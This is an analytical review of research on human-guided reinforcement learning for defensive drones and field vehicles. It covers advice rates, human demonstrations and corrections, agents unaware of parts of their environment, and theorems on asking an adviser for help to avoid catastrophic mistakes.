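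The first term pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. The second pulls it towards the actions in memory, and the third discourages extreme outputs. The weight β decides between the first two. At β = 1 the agent learns only for itself, and at β = 0 it only imitates. (Arabneydi and colleagues print the stored action *u* inside *Q*, but the policy could learn nothing from that term, so this is presumably a slip.)

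The drone experiments used a simpler version. The policy copies the advised action when there is advice and learns from the critic when there is none.

### How much advice the drones needed

Arabneydi and colleagues trained the policy on 1,000 simulated attacks and repeated the training 10 times. Drones that received advice 10% of the time, at random moments, learned faster and won more often than drones without advice. Drones that received advice 20% of the time did better still, and their results varied less between training runs. The researchers suggest that advice guides the learning process, making it less likely to settle on a mediocre policy.

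When the agent received advice 100% of the time, its policy performed poorly in the test configurations and was sensitive to the details of the training and the advice. Arabneydi and colleagues attribute this to the agent having had no opportunity to explore. The failure resembles the collapse of the over-advised student in GridWorld.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they are shown as learning curves without a table of success rates or a significance test. Arabneydi and colleagues also tested no amount of advice between 20% and 100%, so the best amount could be 25% or 80%. All the advice came from a hand-written rule and a previously trained agent, which they call "pseudo-humans" and plan to replace with people.

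### A hundred attackers, and three

In a further test, an overload attack, 50 friendly drones faced 100 hostile ones. The policy trained with 20% advice stopped the attack quickly. Because the training advice came from programs and the drones won without an operator, the test is better evidence for automation than for human-AI collaboration. Arabneydi and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign of how important such collaboration is, because no operator could direct so many drones in real time.

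The decoy attack involved five friendly drones and three hostile ones. The two hostile drones closest to the restricted area were decoys, and the third was the real threat. The friendly drones were fooled by the decoys, but they stopped the attack when a human operator helped them. This was the only part of the study that involved a real person.

More training would probably not have fixed the failure. The middle layer sends every drone after the closest enemy, and the decoys exploit this. The learned policy underneath receives data only on its assigned enemy, so it cannot learn that another one matters more. The system could not have called for help either, because it has no way to detect that a situation is unusual. The operator had to be watching already and had to recognize the trick. Arabneydi and colleagues illustrate both attacks with flight paths and do not say how often the same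 thing would happen in repeated trials.

### People who demonstrate and people who correct

Most of the teaching by real people took place in Islam and colleagues' study. Eleven people gave 500 demonstrations, flying all five drones themselves by setting waypoints. They also gave 500 episodes of "policy correction", in which a trained agent flew the drones and the person intervened when necessary. For comparison, a trained agent that succeeded about 85% of the time produced demonstrations without human help.

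The human teachers were not experts. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists for computing science students and at partner organisations, and 80% had no experience of drone control or defence strategy. The teachers won about 62% of their games in a simple scenario, where the hostile drone followed three fixed waypoints, and 64% in a more complex one, where it flew through a single random waypoint. A hand-written program that sent drones after the target won 60% in the simple scenario and 53% in the complex one. An agent that learned without any teaching eventually won about 90% and 80%, so an agent could outperform its human teachers in both scenarios.

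The new agents learned from a mixture of 30% demonstrations and 70% their own experience. The algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, can add a penalty that makes the agent prefer the demonstrator's action *a*<sub>E</sub>:

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here *l* is zero for the demonstrator's action and a fixed margin, 0.8 in this study, for any other. The penalty disappears only when the agent values the demonstrated action at least 0.8 above the alternative. *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier pilot that left this penalty out because it had not improved learning.

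In the simple scenario, 2,500 demonstrations by a trained agent cut the training needed for a 90% success rate from about 3,500 episodes to 1,600. Replacing 500 of the agent's demonstrations with human ones made no significant difference. Using 5,000 or 10,000 demonstrations helped further, but changing the 30:70 mixture did not.

In the complex scenario, each agent received 500 episodes of one kind of teaching, which allows a direct comparison between the kinds. The table shows results from five training runs per agent, taken from Islam's master's thesis, *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment With Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The last column is the area under the learning curve.

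| Teaching material | Who flew the drones | Final success rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.2% (± 9.8) | 0.69 |
| Human demonstrations | People | 83.8% (± 2.2) | 0.74 |
| Agent demonstrations | A trained agent | 86.2% (± 9.0) | 0.75 |
| Policy correction | A trained agent, with people intervening | 95.3% (± 3.5) | 0.85 |

The first row is doubtful because the thesis lists 74.2% for the untaught agent in both scenarios, but its text gives about 90% in the simple one and 80% in the complex one. The text also gives the gain from policy correction as 10%, but the table implies 21 percentage points.

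The ranking of the methods is more certain than the size of the differences between them. Every run with policy correction finished above every run with human demonstrations or no teaching. Human demonstrations helped less than Islam and colleagues first reported. Their 2023 paper found a significant improvement over no teaching, but its test statistics are too large for a comparison of five runs with five, so they apparently counted many measurements from each run as independent. The thesis compares whole runs and finds that human demonstrations sped up learning but did not significantly raise the final success rate.

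An agent trained on corrected episodes passed 80% within 1,000 episodes. Islam and colleagues report in one part of their paper that an untaught agent needed 3,500 episodes, and in another that it needed at least 5,000. This apparently large reduction doesn't count the training of the earlier agent whose episodes people corrected. A field application would still need somewhere to train that first agent.

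### Why correction may work better

Islam and colleagues think agents learn more from corrected episodes because the episodes are more varied. They plotted where the drones went in 500 winning episodes of each kind. The corrected episodes covered 2,761 more distinct points than the human demonstrations and 4,116 more than the agent's own episodes. People and agents tended to fly in different places, and the corrected episodes covered both areas.

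The variety explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that students do badly when they see only their teacher's route. But the experiment does not separate variety from quality. A corrected episode combines an agent that already wins 85% of the time with a person who steps in when it goes wrong, so these episodes may help because they contain better flying. Adding variety without better flying would have tested the explanation.

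Islam and colleagues also kept only winning episodes. This makes sense when the students learn mostly from their own flying, which includes many defeats. A real vehicle that had to avoid every defeat would have none to learn from, like the GridWorld student that had never fallen into a pit.

The table below separates the advice that came from people from the advice that came from programs.

| Experiment | Source of teaching | Person helping in the test |
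|---|---|---|
| Arabneydi and colleagues, 10%, 20% and 100% advice | Hand-written rule and trained agent | No |
| Arabneydi and colleagues, overload attack | Hand-written rule and trained agent | No |
| Arabneydi and colleagues, decoy attack | Hand-written rule and trained agent | Yes, one operator |
| Islam and colleagues, pilot | Trained agent and seven people | No |
| Islam and colleagues, full study | Trained agent, eleven people, or both | No |

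The pilot used 250 human demonstrations according to the text, but 500 according to a table. In the full study, the final success rates, including the 95%, are for agents flying alone after training, not for people and agents defending the airport together. Islam and colleagues nevertheless present the result as showing that human-AI collaboration works better than people or AI alone.

### What correcting costs the operator

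Participants flew 30 to 40 episodes in about 30 to 40 minutes, or roughly one a minute. At that rate, 500 corrected episodes would take about eight hours of human time, which is realistic, unlike the largest Atari budget.

After each round, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales from 1 to 21. They reported significantly less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting a trained agent than when flying all the drones themselves. They also rated their own performance higher. Physical demand did not differ significantly, which is expected because participants did both tasks with a mouse.

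The order of the rounds weakens the comparison. Everyone flew the drones first and corrected the agent second, so they began the second round with half an hour or more of practice. People in the pilot study had needed time to get used to the interface and the game. The questions also prompted participants to compare each round with the one before. Of the 30 people who agreed to take part, only 11 completed both the demonstrations and the survey, and those who found the study most tiring may have dropped out.

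The ratings also come from a session that required constant attention, with one attack after another and a trained agent that usually won. An operator at an airport might watch for weeks before anything happens. Islam's thesis warns that relying on the system could make operators less alert, causing them to miss the moment when they should intervene.

### The US Army's training cycle

The US Army Research Laboratory was working on related ideas before the airport simulator existed. In 2018 two of its researchers, Barton and Asher, proposed a framework for learning agents that work with soldiers. In *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018) proposed a way to combine demonstrations, interventions and ratings, which researchers had mostly used separately.

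The training method is modelled on how people teach each other. A teacher first shows the student what to do, then steps in when the student goes wrong, and later only comments. The human starts with full control, then shares it with the agent, and finally gives it up.

During the demonstration stage, the agent learns to imitate the human. It also tries to infer a reward function, a rule for scoring actions that would explain the human's behavior. In the intervention stage, the agent performs the task and adds the human's corrections to its demonstrations. It also receives a reward that depends on how much the human had to intervene. In the rating stage, the human's scores adjust both the policy and the inferred reward function. Finally, the human leaves, and the agent continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the inferred reward function. The cycle starts again when there is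 a new task.

Waytowich and colleagues suggest three rules for moving from one stage to the next. The agent can move on when its performance reaches a set level, or when the human sees that it has stopped improving. It can move on when the supply of one kind of human input runs out. Or it can compare its own actions with the human's by their advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

which is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* minus the value of being in that state. The agent moves on when its actions have a greater advantage than the human's.

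This last rule depends on the inferred reward function, and Waytowich and colleagues note that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the scout vehicle from the first section has watched a driver avoid a certain road. It may infer that the road is slow when it is actually mined. The vehicle could then score a fast drive down the road higher than the driver's detour, and so move on to a stage with less supervision.

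None of the rules depends on whether the current situation is familiar. A scout that had performed well in open country for a month would reach the final stage and stay there even when its route first led through a ruined town, because only a new task returns it to demonstrations. The schedule also includes a period when the human is still involved but can't prevent a mistake, because ratings come only after the action.

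The paper contained no experiments, but Waytowich and colleagues planned to try the method on a small drone. Goecks, Waytowich and others later combined imitation and reinforcement learning in a single training procedure. The airport researchers used parts of this Army procedure in the Canadian simulator, although the people there gave only demonstrations and corrections.

The laboratory returned to ratings with GUIDE, a method it developed with Duke University in 2024. A person rates the agent continuously while it acts, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings so that training can continue after the person leaves. In a study with 50 people, ten minutes of ratings raised success rates in simulated games by up to 30% over reinforcement learning alone. Predicting the ratings saves human time, but after the first ten minutes the feedback again comes from a program. In situations the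 person never rated, the program has to extrapolate from the ratings it was trained on.

In 2024, Army researchers also proposed extending interactive learning to command and control, the work of planning and directing operations. A commander would guide a program that helps draw up plans, rather than one that steers a vehicle. The proposal was a research agenda that left open questions such as how to divide roles between people and software. The effects of a bad plan also take much longer to appear than those of a bad turn, so the commander would have more trouble telling the program which decision was at fault.

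### From the simulator to a real airport

Arabneydi and colleagues list safety among the advantages of keeping a human in the loop, because the human can prevent harmful behaviour. Their experiments measure how often the friendly drones win, but not safety, and losing only lowers the score. An agent whose win rate passes 80% after 1,000 episodes has let many attackers through during training.

The best success rate in the airport studies was 95.3%, which means about one attack in 21 still succeeds. Islam and colleagues tested each agent on 30 episodes at a time. If an agent won all 30, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Winning all 150 episodes in five such tests would lower that limit to about 2%, but only for attacks like those in the simulator.

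Those attacks are simple. The airspace is two-dimensional, and the full study had a single attacker. Islam and colleagues describe an enemy that knows the defenders' strategy, but in their experiments the hostile drone follows preset waypoints and does not adapt. The decoy attack was the only test with an attacker designed to exploit the defence, and the defending drones failed it until a person helped.

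The simulated sensors are also more dependable than they look. They have a 5% chance of missing a detection each second, and each miss is independent of the last, so the radar misses a target in its view for three seconds in a row only about once in 8,000 times. A real radar that misses a drone because of a building or interference will probably keep missing it. The simulator's measurement errors are also independent, so an agent can average them out over time, but averaging would not correct the errors of a badly calibrated radar.

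Communication in the simulation is perfect and instant, so an operator's waypoint always reaches the drone. The operator can also pause the attack to think. These two conveniences probably affect the value of human help more than any detail of the learning algorithm does. Without a pause, a 100-second attack leaves a person little time to notice a decoy, work out which drone is the real threat and redirect the defenders, even if nobody is jamming the radio link.

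Islam acknowledges that the real environment differs noticeably from the simulation, and he expects that getting physical drones to work and communicate together would be much harder than getting them to learn in a simulator. None of the airport studies flew a real drone, so they support only the conclusion that people with little training can improve a simulated agent by spending a few hours correcting it.

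The simulated drone battles hardly test the kind of judgment for which Islam and colleagues want a human involved. In their example, a security system detects movement near an airport at night and treats it as an intruder, but a human operator would recognize a routine police patrol. The simulator has no police patrols, and every drone in it belongs to one of two teams, so an agent trained there never has to consider that an unknown aircraft might belong to neither.

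## Agents that do not know parts of their environment exist

An agent trained in the airport simulator has no category for a police patrol, so it cannot ask whether an unknown aircraft is one. The students in Pac-Man and GridWorld had an easier problem, because they knew every available move and only had to learn which was best. Researchers call an agent unaware when its model lacks an action or a feature of the environment. An unaware agent cannot estimate the probability of what is missing or calculate the value of a question it cannot express.

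### Searching for a missing action

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies an agent that knows its list of actions may be incomplete. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the model of states, actions, probabilities and rewards behind most reinforcement learning. The paper adds to the MDP an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and sometimes reveals an action the agent can use from then on.

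Suppose the scout vehicle is stuck in mud. It could free itself by rocking back and forth in a particular rhythm, but its software only has commands for ordinary driving. Each time it explores, it has some chance of finding the rhythm. Halpern and colleagues write this chance as *D(j,t)*, where *j* is the number of undiscovered actions and *t* is the number of attempts, including the current one.

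The chance *D* can change as the search goes on. Someone feeling a new phone for its power button has fewer spots left to check after each miss, so *D* rises. For a mathematician looking for a proof, *D* falls, because each failure suggests that no proof exists. If the agent tests random candidates from a finite list, *D* stays the same.

The table shows how likely the scout is to have missed the rhythm after a given number of attempts, if the rhythm is the only missing action.

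| Chance of discovery on attempt *t* | Still missing after 9 attempts | After 99 | After 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 91% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1/(*t*+1) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/(*t*+1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

The steady 1% search does worst at first but eventually does best. The bottom row is Halpern and colleagues' own example. Its chance of failure after *t* attempts is (*t*+2)/(2(*t*+1)), which stays above one half however long the scout keeps trying.

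They proved that the general condition for learning to act near-optimally is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) = \infty$$

provided that no single attempt is certain to succeed. If the chances of discovery add up to a finite number, some risk of never finding the action always remains, and no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal rewards. It doesn't help if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it brings.

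Even an infinite sum can grow too slowly. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the agent can learn in polynomial time, which computer scientists treat as feasible. If *D* shrinks slightly faster than 1/*t*, roughly as 1/(*t* ln *t*), the agent has to square the number of attempts to halve its risk of failure. Halpern and colleagues conclude that when discovery is this slow, human engineers have to design the actions.

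Their algorithm, URMAX, stops exploring in a given state once the chances of discovery on each attempt, *D*, add up to ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is the number of states and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. With 100 states, a δ of 5% and a constant 1% chance of discovery, the agent needs about 900 attempts in every state. Halpern and colleagues treat *D* as the agent's own estimate. For a vehicle in unfamiliar terrain, I don't see where a reliable estimate would come from.

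Exploring is harmless in this model, but trying the actions it reveals may be harmful. URMAX assumes that any action it has not tried enough times leads to the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to try everything. In the proof, "enough" means about 64 billion trials of each action in each state, for a problem with ten states, a maximum reward of 1, a permitted error of 0.1 and policies whose average reward takes ten steps to get close to its long-run value.

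As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the guarantee means little if the environment contains a trap. Each policy's score is the reward it earns from its worst starting state. If one possible state is a wreck from which no policy can ever earn reward, even the best policy scores zero, and any agent can match that score.

### Hints for a walking robot

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), the same three researchers applied the model to a humanoid robot learning to walk. They defined an action as useless if it destroys the robot, leaves it uncontrollable or changes nothing. The robot becomes aware of a useful action either because someone programmed the action in advance or because the robot simulated it, so exploration takes place in simulation.

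The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge. Each action was a sequence of four postures. In the finer of two versions, each of six leg joints could take three positions, which gives 3²⁴ possible actions, or about 282 billion. Most of these are useless for walking. In 24 hours of random search, the robot found 89 useful ones. The best policy moved it 6.8 centimetres per action.

In another run, a human expert gave hints before the search began. The expert described which directions joints move when people walk, added an action for standing up, and pointed out that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested trying more ankle positions, because small differences there decide whether the robot falls. With this help, the robot found 180 useful actions and moved 8.4 centimetres per action. Its fastest gait was backwards, which somewhat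 surprised the researchers.

In the theory, an expert keeps the chance of discovery from falling below a fixed minimum, no matter how many attempts have failed. Even a minimum of 1% would make the sum in the bottom row of the table infinite. Learning time then depends on the number of useful actions rather than the number of possible ones, which can make learning much faster.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. Rong and colleagues ran each version only once and changed several things together, so the finer ankle positions may account for much of the improvement. They also report that bad hints made the robot do worse than random search, so a real expert is not guaranteed to provide the minimum that the theory assumes. The expert gave all the hints at the start and so had to guess what the robot would be missing.

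### New places and hidden features

Halpern and colleagues thought that unknown states cause no major problems if the agent knows its actions, because it can apply standard methods to new states once it reaches them. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, which needs no expert, in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. When the agent reaches a state it did not know existed, it gives that state the average value of all the states it knows, then learns from experience as usual. Starting out unaware of some states adds a term of about *H*²*S*√*T* to the bound on regret, for *T* episodes of *H* steps in a world with *S* states. Because this term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

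The proof makes two strong assumptions. It assumes that an unknown state is very probably worth no more than the average known state, so the average is still an optimistic estimate. It also assumes that every action has at least a small chance of leading from any state to any other, which rules out traps. A scout following this method would value an unmarked field the same as an average stretch of road, which is a poor estimate if the field may be mined.

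An agent cannot recognize a situation as new if the only change is in a feature that its software cannot represent. To an agent that cannot represent the height of a river, for example, a flooded ford looks exactly like a dry one. If the agent has already crossed the ford many times and received advice about it, Ilhan and colleagues' novelty measure would not prompt it to ask again when the ford floods.

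### An expert who points out what is missing

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) presents an agent that learns from an expert about features of its environment that it did not know existed. "Factored" means that each state is a list of separate features, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has an umbrella. The agent starts out knowing only some of the features and actions, and it cannot observe features or perform actions it does not know about. The motivating example is a program that prescribes a drug until a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that was not in the program's model.

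Other researchers have used an unlimited number of hidden states to model an agent that is unaware of parts of its environment. Innes and Lascarides object that the expert has no word for such a state, so the agent could not ask about it.

Their expert can recommend a better action than the one the agent has just taken, which may be an action the agent did not know. To avoid constant interruptions, the expert does this only when a better action exists and

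$$t - t' > \mu \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\text{Err} > \beta \ \text{ or }\ m > \kappa\big)$$

Here *t* is the current time and *t*′ is the time of the last advice, so the expert waits more than μ steps between recommendations. Err is how far the agent's average reward since the last advice has fallen short of the best policy's, and β is the shortfall the expert tolerates. The last condition applies when the current episode has lasted more than κ steps, which may mean the agent cannot finish because it lacks an essential action. In the main experiments μ was 10, β was 0.1 and κ was 50.

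This tolerance works better for small, frequent losses than for rare disasters. If the scout loses 100 points on a route once in a thousand trips, the long-run average shortfall is 0.1 points a trip. An expert with β at 0.1 could say nothing about the route.

### How a misunderstanding leads to a question

When the expert does recommend an action, the expert is deliberately vague, saying only that it would have been better than another action in the last step. A full description of the situation might include a huge number of features the agent is unaware of. A description limited to the features the agent knows could be false, because the recommendation may not hold in other situations that share those features.

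The agent draws two conclusions from the sentence. The cautious one is that the recommended action is better in at least one situation that looks like this, which will remain true whatever the agent learns later. The bolder one is that the action is better in every such situation, and the agent acts on this conclusion until something contradicts it.

Suppose the scout can cross a river by a ford or by a slower bridge, and its software records its position but not the height of the water. One dry day it takes the bridge, and the operator says the ford would have been better. From then on it takes the ford, even after heavy rain, when the operator says the bridge would have been better. The two pieces of advice contradict each other in the software's records, which show the same position both times.

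The expert is infallible, so the scout must be missing a feature. The scout asks which feature differed between the two occasions, and the operator answers that the river was higher. The scout drops its bolder conclusions about the crossing, adds the river's height to its list of features and starts to learn its effect.

An unexpected reward can also lead to a query. Innes and Lascarides assume that the reward depends only on the state and not on chance. If the scout arrives twice in what looks like the same state but earns 10 points the first time and 4 the second, it asks which unknown feature affects the reward. The operator might answer that the cargo was wet. In both cases the expert names just one feature, even if the agent is missing several, since a human may not be able to explain everything at once.

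Innes and Lascarides proved that the agent's average shortfall eventually settles at or below β, however little the agent knew at the start. The proof assumes that every feature matters to the best policy. Real situations also differ in many irrelevant ways, so an expert could technically answer the scout's question by saying that the two crossings took place on different days of the week. The scout also needs a way to sense the river's height once it knows the height matters.

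### Coffee, umbrellas and widgets

In the smaller experiment, a robot had to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. The problem had six yes-or-no features and four actions, or 256 combinations of state and action. At first the robot knew only one feature, whether its owner had coffee, and one action, moving. It had 1,000 steps to learn, and Innes and Lascarides averaged the results over 50 runs. The robot soon learned of the other relevant features and actions from the expert and settled on the best policy.

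In the larger experiment, a factory task, the agent had to shape, paint and connect two parts to match the quality a customer wanted. The task had 14 features, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. At first, the agent knew of only four actions and one feature, whether the parts were connected. In 10,000 steps, it could try at most 1.3% of the combinations. It still converged on the best behaviour because it learned which features each result depended on, so one trial could provide evidence about many states.

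Innes and Lascarides also varied the expert's tolerance, setting β to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. In the coffee problem, the most tolerant expert usually never mentioned that the robot could fetch an umbrella, because the robot's policy was already good enough and the umbrella would have added only a little reward. In the factory problem, the agent had much more to discover, and the expert's tolerance had a larger effect on how quickly the agent discovered it and approached the best policy.

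When the agent learns of a new feature, it also has to decide what to do with its earlier experience. It has no record of the river's height on past trips, so it can't add the feature to its old data. Innes and Lascarides have the agent discard the raw counts but keep the conclusions it drew from them. Suppose the scout is 80% sure that a safe crossing depends only on its load, and 20% sure that it depends only on its speed. When it hears about the river's height, it moves a tenth of each probability to a version that includes the height. That leaves it 72% sure of load alone, 18% sure of speed alone, 8% sure of load and height, and 2% sure of speed and height.

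A comparison agent erased what it had learned about the effects of actions and the values of states after each discovery. It learned more slowly in both problems, though it eventually reached the best policy in the coffee problem. The difference could matter more for a field vehicle than it did in these experiments, because a scout that erased its knowledge this way would be unusable while it relearned how to drive each time an operator mentioned a new hazard.

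### If the expert is a person

The expert in these experiments was a program that had complete information about the problem and always answered truthfully. A human operator would probably know only roughly how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The agent could also ask unlimited questions without penalty, because Innes and Lascarides left advice budgets to future work.

They also left fallible experts to future work. Their agent treats every contradiction as a sign that a feature is missing. Suppose an operator compares the same two actions twice in identical situations and is right 90% of the time. The two answers will contradict each other 18% of the time, and the agent will ask what was different. Nothing was different and the operator made a mistake, but the protocol gives the operator no way to say so.

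People contradict themselves when they teach. *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions For Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021) describes people who, while instructing a software agent, corrected their own mistakes partway through an instruction and rephrased instructions the agent had not understood. An agent in the field would need to distinguish such corrections from evidence that its model of the environment is missing a feature, perhaps by asking the operator to confirm the advice before asking what had changed.

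Innes and Lascarides also had the agent and the expert communicate in a formal language. The agent in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023) learns new concepts from what a teacher says when correcting it, which is closer to ordinary conversation. Some of these corrections are partial, so the experimenters had to make sure that any colour needed for a partly stated rule also appeared in a full correction. Otherwise the agent would have remained unaware of the colour and could not have learned the rule.

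Innes and Lascarides' agent can't discover an action that the expert doesn't know about, like the unmapped riverbed. It takes random actions 10% of the time, but only from its current list, and it has no equivalent of Halpern and colleagues' explore action. An agent could search for new actions in simulation and ask an expert about missing features, which would cover some of the gaps in each method.

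The agent also has to survive its mistakes. The expert recommends a better action only after the agent has taken a worse one, and the agent needs two conflicting recommendations to discover a feature like the river's height. The scout makes its second mistake because it follows the first correction, and if the flooded ford destroys the scout, it cannot use the second. The coffee robot can try again after getting wet because a new episode begins whenever its owner has coffee.

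## What can be proved when mistakes are permanent

The expert in Innes and Lascarides' work corrects the agent only after a mistake, but an agent that may meet a trap has to ask before it acts. Several researchers have tried to prove how rarely such an agent can ask and still avoid traps. A theorem holds in every environment that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, so whether it applies to a real vehicle and its operator depends on how well they fit those assumptions.

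### Handing single actions to an adviser

In delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy proposed in 2019, the agent can let an adviser take any single action in its place. The agent then sees what the adviser did and what happened next.

The agent starts with *N* hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how the adviser behaves in it. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap and that, in every state, it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. If ε is 5%, for example, the adviser can choose a poor but harmless action almost 19 times out of 20.

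Because the adviser never enters traps, the agent can treat any action the adviser might take as safe. The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and works out the best policy for it. The agent takes each action in that policy only if the adviser would have some chance of taking it under every hypothesis that is still possible. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. It then updates the probabilities using everything it has seen, including the adviser's choice.

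No algorithm can solve Kosoy's twin environments alone, but an agent with an adviser can solve them with one question. Suppose the agent draws the hypothesis in which *a* is the good action and *b* leads into the trap. The other hypothesis is still possible, and under it the adviser would never take *a*, so the agent delegates. The adviser takes *a*, which rules out the other hypothesis, and from then on the agent can take *a* by itself.

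With a longer list, some far-fetched hypothesis would nearly always rule out an action. The agent therefore drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. It may drop the true hypothesis and then drive into a trap, but the probability of dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(*N* − 1).

The agent delegates only when the adviser's choice will be informative, so it cannot delegate forever. Kosoy shows that each delegation provides, on average, an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln *N*, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln *N*/(ηε).

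With suitable settings, and if γ is close enough to 1, the regret satisfies

$$\text{Regret} < C\left[N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Regret here is a fraction of the most reward the agent could earn. |*A*| is the number of actions, *t̄* reflects how much reward a recoverable mistake can lose, and *C* is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. An agent with discount factor γ plans over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If it plans over 16 times as many steps, the bound on regret halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles, so the agent delegates about an eighth as often.

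The regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can end up better than its adviser. An agent that always delegated would avoid every trap but might earn very little reward. However, the agent can outdo the adviser only if the adviser at least occasionally takes the best action. If the operator never drives through the unmapped riverbed from the first section, Kosoy's theorem does not apply.

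The theorem also requires the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions to be finite, and the number of hypotheses can be very large. Suppose the scout vehicle faces 20 roads, each of which may or may not contain a mine. This gives about a million hypotheses, so *N*⁶ is about 10³⁶. If *C* is around 1, the bound falls below 100% regret only for an agent that plans over more than 10³⁶ steps. A real agent would probably do much better than this worst case, and Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions. The designer also has to choose η and the length of the intervals for one particular planning horizon, so an agent with settings for a month has no guarantee for a year.

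### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) considered only survival, not reward. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the agent's chance of surviving the whole mission.

An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, while one with a payoff of 0.9999 has about a 90% chance. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. The totals would then be 999 and 999.9, and the two agents would look almost equally good.

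Even 0.9999 is too low for a longer mission, because over 10,000 steps the chance of survival is back to 37%. The risk per step has to shrink as the mission gets longer. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor, an expert whose behaviour they take to be acceptably safe, and define regret as

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where *T* is the number of steps, *x* is the situation, *y* is the agent's action, π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy and μ is the payoff. They want this total, and not only its average per step, to approach zero for longer and longer missions. An agent on a long mission must therefore be more careful from the first step than an agent on a short one.

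When the agent queries the mentor, it learns what the mentor would do in the current situation and does the same. It never sees the payoffs. A real driver who gets across a field learns that there was no explosion, but not how likely one was.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

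The difference in safety between the mentor's action for the current situation *x* and the mentor's action for an earlier situation *x*′ is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. If the situations are similar, the mentor's earlier action is therefore nearly as safe as the one the mentor would choose now.

### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, an agent must in general keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly fails to survive in a case where the mentor certainly would.

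The proof uses an environment that is as unhelpful as local generalization allows. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range made up of many equal sections, and the agent has two actions. In each section, a coin flip decides which action is perfectly safe throughout. The other action is perfectly safe at the borders and most dangerous in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the borders, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about neighbouring sections from an answer about one section.

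In a mission of a million steps with 100 questions, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, the agent can ask about at most 1% of the sections. It has to guess in the others, so it takes the wrong action on about 495,000 steps. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is only about 4 in a million.

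There must be many more sections than questions, or the agent could ask about most sections. But with too many sections, each is so narrow that local generalization keeps even the wrong action fairly safe. If there were as many sections as steps, an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues choose a number in between, which is always possible if questions become rare. Knowing *L* and all the situations in advance would not help the agent.

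### When the mentor's policy has a pattern

Real environments are rarely this arbitrary. An operator might send the scout through a ford whenever the water is below a certain level and over the bridge otherwise. An agent that knows the operator follows a rule like this only has to learn the level.

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a class of policies by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The water-level rules have a VC dimension of 1, because either answer is possible for any single level, but no such rule chooses the bridge at a low level and the ford at a higher one. In the example with 10,000 sections, every combination of answers is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit as missions get longer.

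Plaut and colleagues proved that regret and the query rate both fall towards zero if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has finite VC dimension. The situations must also be spread out, so that no group of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution. Otherwise an enemy could keep presenting water levels ever closer to the operator's cut-off, where the agent is most likely to guess wrong.

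The situations do not need to be spread out if the policy class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. Under this condition, a good learner makes a limited number of mistakes even if an enemy picks every situation. Even the simple water-level rules fail the condition if the level can be any number between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues show that some policy classes that fail it are still manageable, but they have not settled whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against such an enemy. This gap is important for a military vehicle because the other side has every reason to create situations that confuse it.

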